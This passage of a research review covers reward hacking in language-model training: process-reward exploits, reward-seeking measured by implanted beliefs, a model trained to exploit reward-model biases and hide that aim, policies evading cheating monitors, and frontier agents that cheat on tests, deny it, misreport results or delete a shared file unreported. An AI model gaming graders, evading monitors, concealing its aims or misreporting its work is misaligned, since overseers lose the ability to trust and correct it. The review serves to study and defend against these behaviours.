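| 3 (wrong) | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

Adding more steps at 0.9 raises the sum but leaves the minimum at 0.2.

With the sum, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's training collapsed at step 25. The model learned to write high-scoring plans for solving problems without solving them. By step 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30%, down from 39.5% at the start. With the minimum, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The best version did about as well as one trained on correct answers, and reached the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks in about 30% as many steps.

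At step 270, however, the share of correct answers dropped sharply while the process reward climbed. The policy had started to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The process reward model scores each step without using what comes after it, so a harmless opening gets the same score whether or not it is the entire answer. Cheng and colleagues saw hacking in every run that relied on the process reward model alone, and concluded that changing the algorithm can delay it but not prevent it.

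Their remedy was to supply true answers for about 800 of the 8,000 training problems. This run stayed stable and reached the highest average accuracy, 53.3%, compared with 48.3% for training on correct answers alone. Most of that lead came from one small benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. But the mixture also scored highest with the two other starting models, by 2 to 3 points.

A few true answers don't protect against every exploit. When the team doubled the weight of the process rewards in another run, long, repetitive solutions that ended in the right answer began to appear at step 361, and training collapsed by step 365. A developer who checked the policy every 50 steps could easily have missed the change until after the collapse.

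### DeepSeek's reasons for avoiding step scores

DeepSeek used rules instead of learned critics for its reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons why process reward models did not work well. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to decide whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. Third, the team considers reward hacking inevitable once a process reward model is introduced, and retraining the reward model takes more computing power and complicates the whole process. The team still found these models useful for choosing among finished answers, where the policy doesn't learn from the scores.

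"Inevitable" overstates the published evidence, since some of the runs with true answers stayed stable. But DeepSeek had also seen hacking with a critic that scores finished answers. As the helpfulness reward from that critic rose, the model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final training stage.

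The first two objections apply even more strongly to open-ended work. Each step of a proof is either valid or not, but a novelist may write a weak chapter that makes a later one possible, and a researcher may learn a lot from a failed search.

### Step scores for agents

Agents' work at least divides naturally into steps, because each action produces a visible result. In *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a process reward model scores each action several times based on its result. The reward for the step is the average of these scores plus the final outcome reward. The scorer therefore has more evidence than the policy's own account of its progress. The paper reports that the extra signal helps on long tasks, but this doesn't show how far a policy can be trained before it exploits the scorer.

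*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports exploitation in agents that edit videos. The step scores encouraged inspecting the footage, reasoning and reflecting. After update 30, these scores kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a final result. This can be harder to notice than a reply of "Happy Birthday" to a mathematics problem, because the agent can seem diligent if nobody checks the finished work.

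Reducing the weight of the step scores to zero between updates 20 and 30 mitigated the problem. On three types of task, the resulting agent averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for one trained only on outcomes. So the schedule removed the harm, but the gap is too small to be good evidence of a benefit.

Another safeguard is to reward steps only when the outcome is good. *OpenReward* (2025) trains a critic that uses tools to check long outputs, and rewards its tool use only if its final judgment is correct. The critic searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the judgment was rewarded. The researchers don't claim to have eliminated reward hacking. Their method also requires knowing which judgment is correct, but an agent writing a research report usually has only another critic's opinion of the result.

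Developers could instead give a bonus only once for each milestone, such as finding five relevant sources. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that this stops an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly but can still change which runs the policy learns to produce. An agent might look for a fifth source when three would have made a better report.

Very few of these studies use an independent measure to test for exploitation. The video-editing study compared the step scores with an outcome reward that was also used in training, so errors in that reward could go unnoticed. Goel and colleagues did use outside graders and human experts, but their critic scored complete research plans. For research reports and other long documents, no well-documented experiment appears to have trained a policy on learned progress scores and had independent experts judge the finished documents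 as training continued.

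## Models that act on their beliefs about the grader

The policy that answered mathematics problems with "Happy Birthday" found a high-scoring reply by chance and didn't need any information about being scored. A more capable model can also form beliefs about its grader, meaning whatever scores or monitors its work, and act on them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, call this reward-seeking. A "belief" here is information that the model acts on, so researchers can test for one by changing that information and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes.

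Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. A coding model may learn to skip every difficult test, which raises its score. This is reward hacking, but it isn't reward-seeking if the model does no reasoning about how scoring works. Another model may answer honestly because it believes the grader rewards honesty. It is seeking reward, but it does what its developers want.

The difference matters when a developer replaces the critic. A policy with a fixed habit will keep it at first, and the new critic can penalise that habit. A reward-seeker can adapt to what it believes about the new critic, including any flaws it knows of. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against such a model's bad behaviour may change only its beliefs about what graders reward, not its underlying preferences.

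### Changing what a model believes

A reward-seeker and a well-aligned model can behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals which it is. In one test, a user asked for a random odd number, while a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even ones. A checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

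But models don't always write down such reasoning. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that on tests of this kind, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but chose their final actions to suit it in 39–42%. Tests that state the grader's preference in the prompt are also unreliable, because some models recognise the test and side with the user for that reason.

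In this study, published on July 21, 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They trained two copies of the same model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain feature, such as double quotation marks in code, and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the feature:

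$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader prefers it}) - R(\text{other party prefers it}).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. To compare features with different starting rates, the researchers usually converted each rate $R$ to log-odds, $\ln \frac{R}{1-R}$, before subtracting. On this scale, a rise from 90% to 99% counts as 2.40, while a rise from 50% to 59% counts as only 0.36.

The documents need a second party because a model that learns only the grader's preference might follow it to please users, assuming they share it. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that European law required a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must want that style too.

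The documents also leave out how models respond to these preferences, because a model might imitate what it reads. In an Anthropic experiment that supports this concern, training on documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it could make a model hack more or less often, depending on how the documents portrayed it.

To test the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one the grader and one the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it failed for the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this failure to that version's training, not to the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

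### How o3 changed during training

The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that trained o3 for capabilities, without safety training. It covered three choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. Testing every pair of parties in both directions required training 36 copies of each checkpoint.

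The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, tended to grow from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. Those gaps should have grown too if later checkpoints had simply become better at absorbing the documents or more obedient to authority. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on short Python tasks but mixed on some others, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

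The team then tested honesty instead of coding style. In one evaluation, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but it can't complete the task without that tool. The table shows how often two of the checkpoints broke the promise. In each condition, OpenAI's leadership and the grader had opposite preferences.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
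|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.21 |

Before it trained on any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. Learning that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed little, while learning that the grader rewards honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. A second evaluation, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

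Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour rose after this training from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the specific exploits these models had learned, so the models seem to have picked up a broader tendency to satisfy graders as well.

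The evidence for a trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short coding problems. Because the checkpoints had no safety training, the results don't show how the released o3 behaves. The method also can't easily show that a model doesn't seek reward, because a gap of zero could also mean that the documents failed to change the model's beliefs.

Højmark and colleagues report that when Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, it detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it, but when Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

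### A model built to exploit its reward model

In early 2025, Anthropic built a model to exploit its reward model and hide that aim. Four teams then investigated it in an "auditing game". In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, and they released their version in December 2025.

The replication had three stages. First, the researchers trained the model on synthetic documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or give numbers with unnecessary decimal places. Next, they generated several answers to each prompt, scored each by how many applicable biases it exploited, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. They kept five of the biases out of this stage. Finally, they had Claude try to make the model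 reveal its aim, and trained the model to conceal it.

After the second stage, the model also exploited the five held-out biases more often. It had read about them but had never received a reward for exploiting them, so rewarding each bias separately can't explain the increase. The model was applying what it had learned about reward models in general. A version trained only to imitate high-scoring answers generalised less well.

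The concealment training also worked. Automated questioning had often got the model to reveal its aim, but after the training it almost never did, even when the questioner already knew the aim. Two indirect methods also failed, one that had the model write the user's side of the conversation and one that had it complete a description of an assistant that behaved strangely. On Anthropic's original model, these methods had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively.

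Looking inside the model was more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features researchers can examine. One feature was active both when the model exploited a bias and when it processed the documents describing the biases. But the team knew what to look for and did not run a new auditing game, so it is unclear whether an auditor would have recognised the feature's meaning.

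The model shows that a language model can aim to exploit the grader's biases while passing conversational tests, and it gives auditors a test case in which the aim is already known. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an aim, because the researchers taught the model about the biases, gave it an incentive to exploit them and trained it to hide that it was doing so.

### Using a monitor without rewarding evasion

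A developer can subtract a penalty from the reward when a monitor detects cheating. But the monitor then becomes part of the grader, and a policy can raise its score by cheating in ways the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) cite an Anthropic experiment, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026), as an example of a policy that learned to get around an LLM judge. They also cite it as evidence that reward hacking could generalise to more dangerous behaviour, including autonomous cyberattacks.

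Their own method, GRAFT, leaves the reward unchanged and uses the monitor to decide which part of the model learns from each answer. They add two sets of neurons to the model, one permanent and one removable. They also train the model on separate tasks where it cannot cheat, with the removable set switched off.

| Source of the update | Permanent set | Removable set |
|---|---|---|
| Answer that the monitor did not flag | Normal update | Normal update |
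| Answer that the monitor flagged | No update | Double update |
| Separate task without opportunities to cheat | Normal update | Switched off |

After training, the researchers delete the removable set and, ideally, the cheating with it.

The researchers tested GRAFT on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that solved arithmetic puzzles by writing code. Their monitor detected only one kind of cheating. When they penalized the cheating it detected, that kind disappeared, but the model learned to cheat in another way on about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on that monitor could have concluded that the model was honest. With GRAFT, the full model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts, but deleting the removable neurons reduced all cheating to nearly zero. When cheating was impossible, the final model solved about 16 percentage points more of the puzzles than the original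 model did.

GRAFT can stop even cheating that the monitor misses, perhaps because a policy that already earns high reward from detectable cheating has little to gain from finding another kind. The removable neurons may also learn features common to several kinds of cheating. If they don't, undetected cheating can survive the deletion. Deletion can also remove useful skills, because unflagged answers update both sets of neurons. GRAFT often performed worse on the intended task than a penalty did.

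The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and simple rule-based monitors. Ward and colleagues also chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the results don't show how often penalties fail in practice. They also tried a 32-billion-parameter model on longer coding tasks, but it learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, which can't adapt to a monitor. When told to cheat, this model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, while the untrained model cheated about 30% of the time. They ran each method only once in this test, and without the instruction to cheat, most methods had similarly low cheating rates.

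### Do the newest models cheat less?

Cheating still seemed widespread in July 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them denied it when asked.

Results from late 2026 look much better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that TechRadar reported on December 6, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and scores each by the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table combines the tracker's figure for Gemini 4 Neon with figures from press reports by Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, and 何 (2026), *OpenAI與Anthropic新模型評測出爐 複雜任務作弊率大降至5%以下*.

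| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts other behavior besides tricks that raise a score. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

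These rates depend heavily on the test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which covered 13 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated, although it is much older than the models in the table. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an unfinished benchmark on which Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time, compared with 4.1% on Gray Swan's test. Fable 5.2 averaged about 10% on the unfinished benchmark. Gray Swan's figures are good evidence that models differ greatly on the same tasks, but they don't show how often models cheat in everyday use.

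### Better aims or better prediction

A model may cheat less because it has better aims or because it has become better at predicting when a grader will object. The two explanations predict the same result on an ordinary test, but different results when the model's beliefs about the grader change.

| Situation | If the model has better aims | If it predicts the grader better |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary test that penalises cheating | Rarely cheats | Rarely cheats |
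| It believes the grader rewards cheating and users object | Rarely cheats | Often cheats |
| It believes that nobody will grade the work | Rarely cheats | Hard to predict, since no grader guides it |

In November 2026, peralice tested whether models cheat less when told they are being measured, using an environment designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line that told the model the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

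That sensitivity doesn't prove reward-seeking. The line may have told the model something about what the people running the environment wanted, and a model with good aims would take that into account. The OpenAI and Apollo study removed this ambiguity by giving the grader and the other party opposite preferences. Without the added line, Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1, which could reflect better aims or a suspicion that it was being tested anyway.

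Other observations by peralice suggest that the improvement is narrow. Fable 5.2 exploited the scoring of a programming task that was not designed as a trap. In some of its apparently honest solutions, it misreported the numbers that its code used. It seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

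A stronger test would repeat the OpenAI and Apollo experiment on successive released models, with cheating as the behaviour tested. If the newer models have better aims, they should rarely cheat, whatever grader preference the documents describe. If they are only better at predicting graders, they should cheat more when they believe the grader rewards it. Højmark and colleagues caution that the method may stop working if future models can recognise implanted beliefs, so developers would also need to examine models' internal activity and their behaviour on real work.

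## Combining several critics

A policy trained against one critic can exploit any of that critic's errors, but if several critics score every output, the policy has to find errors that they share. Researchers call such a group of critics an ensemble, or a panel when its members are LLM judges. If each of three critics overrates 10% of bad stories and their errors are independent, all three will overrate only 0.1% of bad stories. An ensemble's value depends partly on how it combines the scores, but mostly on how independent the critics' errors are.

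### Three rules for combining scores

The simplest rule takes the mean of the critics' scores. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score. A third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

$$R = \text{mean}(r) - \lambda \,\text{var}(r),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table applies each rule to two outputs, with $\lambda$ at 0.5.

| Rule | Scores of 9, 4 and 5 | Scores of 6, 6 and 6 |
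|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6 | 6 |
| Worst case | 4 | 6 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 3.67 | 6 |

The first output's scores differ from their mean by 3, −2 and −1, so their variance is (9 + 4 + 1)/3, or 4.67. The two outputs have the same mean, but the other rules rank the one that the critics agree on higher. This is reasonable if the 9 is an error, but if it came from the only critic that judged an unusual story correctly, these rules would discourage good work.

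If the critics' scores are averaged, a policy can keep gaining reward by inflating a single critic's score. The worst-case rule, which uses the lowest score, prevents this as long as at least one critic doesn't overrate the output. But it works only if the critics use the same scale, and training on comparisons determines only the differences between a critic's scores, not their level. If one critic scores everything three points lower than the others, its score will usually be the lowest and the others will have little influence. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

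### Why more critics help less and less

Let each critic's error have variance $s$, and let $c$ be the correlation between the errors of any two critics. The error of the mean of $k$ critics then has the variance

$$\frac{1}{k^2}\left[\,k\,s + k(k-1)\,c\,s\,\right] = s\left(c + \frac{1-c}{k}\right).$$

The first term in the square brackets is the sum of the critics' variances. The second adds the covariance $cs$ once for each of the $k(k-1)$ ordered pairs of critics. As $k$ grows, the part that depends on $k$ approaches zero, but $cs$ remains.

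| Number of critics | Error variance if $c = 0$ | Error variance if $c = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $s$ | $s$ |
| 2 | $0.5s$ | $0.8s$ |
| 5 | $0.2s$ | $0.68s$ |
| 10 | $0.1s$ | $0.64s$ |
| Unlimited | 0 | $0.6s$ |

Two independent critics do better than any number of critics whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. Five such critics are equivalent to only $1/0.68$, or about 1.5, independent ones. Training against the whole ensemble favours outputs that all its members overrate, so a correlation measured beforehand may be lower than the correlation during training.

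### Reward models that differ only in their random seed

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by Coste, Anwar and colleagues, was the first study to use ensembles against overoptimization in language models. It followed Gao's simulated-judge design, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. The researchers trained five proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. They also ran a version with 25% of the labels wrong, because human labellers often disagree.

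The first experiments used best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples and proxies with 44 million parameters. Compared with the average single proxy, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. The gold score never fell with the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, but with the mean it eventually fell when the labels were noisy.

PPO was a harder test, and without a KL penalty, the worst-case rule and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered its final score. With noisy labels, disagreement among the five proxies grew about 2.5 times during PPO training when the policy was trained on their mean score, but only by about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy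 trained on the mean was exploiting errors that only some of the proxies made.

Ensembles of four and five members performed about equally well in most cases, so Coste and colleagues expect little gain from adding more. But all five proxies shared a base model and training data, and using different seeds can't remove errors that come from either.

### Errors that every critic shared

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, tested whether deeper differences between critics would help, using human preferences instead of a gold model's. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of text each one learned from. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. They combined these into ensembles of five. In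 some ensembles the members had different pretraining, and in others they had the same pretraining but different fine-tuning.

The 25 models performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on pairs of summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 outputs, they disagreed more than half the time. The table shows how often the selected summaries beat the original policy's, according to a larger reward model.

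| Critic that selected the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the critics, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, an LLM that had not been trained on those preferences, as a judge. It also preferred the ensemble of differently pretrained critics for summaries. For an assistant's answers, it preferred both kinds of ensemble to a single model, with no significant difference between the two kinds.

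Models trained with reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8% for both preferred and rejected answers, so counting lists there would not have revealed the problem in advance. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post, although the labellers had only slightly favoured longer summaries and copied text. When the reward was factual accuracy, news summaries became very short and left out numbers, presumably because this avoided getting them wrong.

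Policies trained against the individual members developed the same habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad, but can all misjudge outputs far from their training data in the same way. For example, all five critics can share the length error that Gao and colleagues described, and give high scores to a summary twice as long as any they have seen. No rule for combining the scores helps then, because even the lowest is high and their variance is small.

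### What disagreement cannot reveal

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, made this argument precise. Suppose each critic's error is the sum of a part that all the critics share and an independent part of its own. Then

$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(\text{shared}) + \frac{\text{Var}(\text{own})}{k},$$

$$\text{average disagreement} = \frac{k-1}{k}\,\text{Var}(\text{own}),$$

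where disagreement is the variance of the critics' scores for one output. The shared part affects the mean but not the disagreement. If three critics all give a story 8, it may deserve an 8, or it may deserve a 5 and all three may be wrong by 3. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish them.

A developer needs outside evidence to detect errors that the critics share, and that evidence can mislead too. If a reference judge underrates a story, the critics will all seem to share the error of overrating it. Afrin and Shihab show that two references with independent errors can correct for this, but such references are hard to find for open-ended work.

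They also calculated how much a search can exploit the remaining error. If a developer samples $N$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest mean score, the critics overrate the winner on average by at most

$$\sqrt{2\,v \ln N},$$

where $v$ is the variance of the mean's error. The result assumes that the errors are light-tailed and that the critics aren't too generous or too harsh on average. For a single critic with $v = 1$ and 100 samples, the limit is about 3.03. Five critics with a correlation of 0.6 reach the same limit at about 870 samples, and an unlimited number of them at about 2,150. Five independent critics would reach it only at 10 billion. The same limit holds for a policy that adapts to the scores only if the critics' errors stay equally well behaved on its new outputs, and training often breaks that condition.

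Correlations between real critics appear to be high. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models from three model families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. The true number may be higher, because the team measured errors against another learned critic. They also cite a study by Kohli in which nine frontier judges from seven model families were equivalent to about two independent judges. A correlation of about 0.44 is enough to produce that result under the formula above.

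In another test, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. A weak model had written the answers, and at least one was correct on about 37% of the problems. Choosing by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer on 10.0% of the problems, compared with 10.8% for both the worst-case rule and a penalty for disagreement, and 7.5% for the best single critic. Chance could explain all of these differences from the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, though more cautious rules did slightly better with small reward models on summaries. Together with Coste's results, this suggests that caution helps most when the individual critics are noisy.

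### Merging several critics into one

An ensemble has to run every critic on every output. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single model that runs as fast as any one of them. WARM, a 2024 method, averages reward models trained under different conditions.

In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the variety inside one model. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of its internal layers. One expert processes every token, and a router chooses which of the other seven also process it. After training the model on preferences, they merge the experts back into ordinary layers by taking a weighted average.

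The researchers trained policies with PPO against 1.1-billion-parameter critics and used a 13-billion-parameter gold model as the reference. With an ordinary reward model, the gold score rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, the score also declined after its peak but ended much higher. An LLM judge compared the policies' answers. The policy trained with the best merged model won 22.0% of comparisons against one trained with the mean of four reward models, lost 17.6% and tied the rest. Another version of the merged model lost to the same four-model ensemble, 11.8% to 17.1%.

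The clearer advantage of merging is speed. The four-model ensemble took about four times as long as a single reward model, both to train and to score a batch. The merged model took twice as long as a single model to train, but no longer to score. But a merged critic gives only one score, so a developer can't use the worst-case rule or look for disagreement. Its experts also start as copies of the same layers, so merging can't be expected to remove errors they all inherited. Fu and Xue acknowledge that both ensembles and weight averaging remain vulnerable to shared biases.

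### Judges from different companies as the reward

Judges from different companies should make more varied errors than copies of one model. Two studies from 2026 used such panels to train a policy. In one, the panel did worse than a single judge under every combination rule. In the other, a panel beat the best single judge only when the researchers dropped answers that its members strongly disagreed on.

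In *EvoLM*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with five small judges from four developers. The model averaged between 66.2% and 67.7% on twelve benchmarks, depending on the combination rule, compared with 69.3% when trained with one small Qwen judge. The researchers suggest that combining judges did worse because they used the scoring scale differently. Suppose one judge gives two stories 2 and 9, while another gives them 7 and 6. The stories' mean scores are 4.5 and 7.5, so the first judge largely decides the outcome because its scores are further apart. The single judge may also have been a lucky choice, since changing only its size moved the average between 66.5% and 69.3% with no clear trend.

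In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions with rubrics. They tried five single judges and two panels of two judges, and measured the results on HealthBench.

| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite alone | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone (best single judge) | 0.339 |
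| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

An answer counted as disputed if its two ratings differed by more than 30% of the scale. The method replaces a disputed answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in the group. This gives the answer an advantage of zero in GRPO, so the policy learns nothing from it, whereas the variance penalty would push the policy away from it. Only about 5% of answers were disputed for the first pair.

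Each judge's confidence weight comes from the probabilities it assigns to the ratings from 1 to 5. If the rating has variance $\text{Var}$ under those probabilities, the weight is $1/(1+\text{Var})$. Suppose one judge puts 90% on a 4 and 10% on a 5. Its expected rating is 4.1 and its weight is 0.92. Another judge puts 50% on a 2 and 50% on a 4, so its expected rating is 3 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted mean of the two expected ratings is 3.71, compared with a plain mean of 3.55.

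The best panel's lead over the best single judge is larger than the choice of test questions would explain, but the confidence intervals don't cover variation between training runs, which may be large. On a subset of 1,000 test questions, dropping no answers gave 0.314, a threshold of 30% gave 0.330, and a threshold of 35% gave only 0.273. It is hard to see why raising the threshold from 30% to 35% would do so much harm. The team also chose the 30% threshold on that subset, which slightly favours the method.

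GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the evaluator, but the best panel still came first when a judge from another company regraded the answers. On difficult science questions with known answers, where Liu and colleagues trained each version five times, the best panel did not score significantly higher than the best single judge (0.412 versus 0.406). So the evidence that a panel of judges from different companies makes a better reward is promising in medicine and weak elsewhere.

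### Cost and shared blind spots

Adding a judge makes scoring more expensive, and a developer could spend the same money on finding one better judge. In Liu's medical experiment, replacing the worst single judge with the best raised the score by 0.043, while moving from the best single judge to the best panel added 0.025. But a developer can't tell which judge is best without a reference evaluation. A developer can also combine several better critics, since Coste and colleagues found that ensembles still helped when the reward models were larger.

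A more serious objection is that critics trained on similar text have similar blind spots, even when different companies built them. In Liu's experiment, for example, the model's answers averaged 1,610 characters before training and between about 3,000 and 4,700 after training with any of four judges from three companies. If every judge favours long answers, averaging their scores leaves that bias in place, and it may not show up as disagreement between them.

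Judges from different companies can still correct some of one another's errors. *AURA-Eval* (2026) used panels only for evaluation. Its most accurate three-judge panels combined models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while panels with two models from one company ranked lower. Researchers searching for outputs that fool a critic can also look for outputs on which critics disagree. But agreement among critics is weak evidence that an output is good, particularly after a policy has trained against them.

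Correlation between critics limits how much averaging can reduce their error, so adding one critic of a different kind can help more than adding many similar ones. For example, the mean of the five critics with a correlation of 0.6 has an error variance of $0.68s$. If a sixth critic has the same error variance $s$ but its errors are independent of theirs, and it gets half the total weight, the variance falls to $(0.68s + s)/4$, or $0.42s$, which is lower than any number of the original critics could reach. The extra critic might be a test suite for code or a human reader for a story, though the reader's errors won't be fully independent of those of critics that learned from human preferences.

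## Training critics on adversarial examples

Adversarial training is meant to correct the errors of individual critics, which adding critics to an ensemble leaves in place. Developers train an attacker, a model that learns to write bad outputs that the critic scores highly. They label those outputs as bad, retrain the critic on them and train a new attacker against the retrained critic, repeating until the attacker fails. Amodei and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2016, with people judging what the attacker found, but they did not build it. Paying people to label every output would have been expensive.

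### Adv-RM: an attacker with two critics

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, replaced the human labellers with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains the attacker with reinforcement learning on the reward

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} r_1 - \lambda r_2 & \text{if } r_1 > T \\ r_1 - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$r_1$ is the target critic's score and $r_2$ is the second critic's, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold $T$ is the target's average score for an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt, and $C$ makes any output below the threshold rank below any output above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ from 8 to 12. The table shows three invented outputs, with $\lambda = 10$ and $T = 0$.

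| Output | Target's score | Second critic's score | Gap | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer that the target overrates | 6 | 2 | 4 | −14 |
| Bad answer that fools only the target | 1 | −2 | 3 | 21 |
| Bad answer that fools neither | −1 | −4 | 3 | Lower than both |

If the reward were just the gap between the scores, the attacker would favour the good answer, which both critics score highly. The heavy weight on the second critic steers the attacker towards answers that are probably poor. Without the threshold, the answer that fools neither critic would get the highest reward, 39. In a simulated test, 93% of attacks succeeded with the full method, 16% with equal weights and none without the threshold.

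A large disagreement between critics also suggests that an output is unlike their training data, so the team kept only attacks with a far larger weighted gap than ordinary answers have. They used a gold model, as Gao and colleagues had, to check whether such outputs are poor. The gap's correlation with the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's outputs, compared with −0.05 among ordinary answers. Extreme disagreement is therefore a useful warning, but penalising small disagreements during policy training may mostly add noise.

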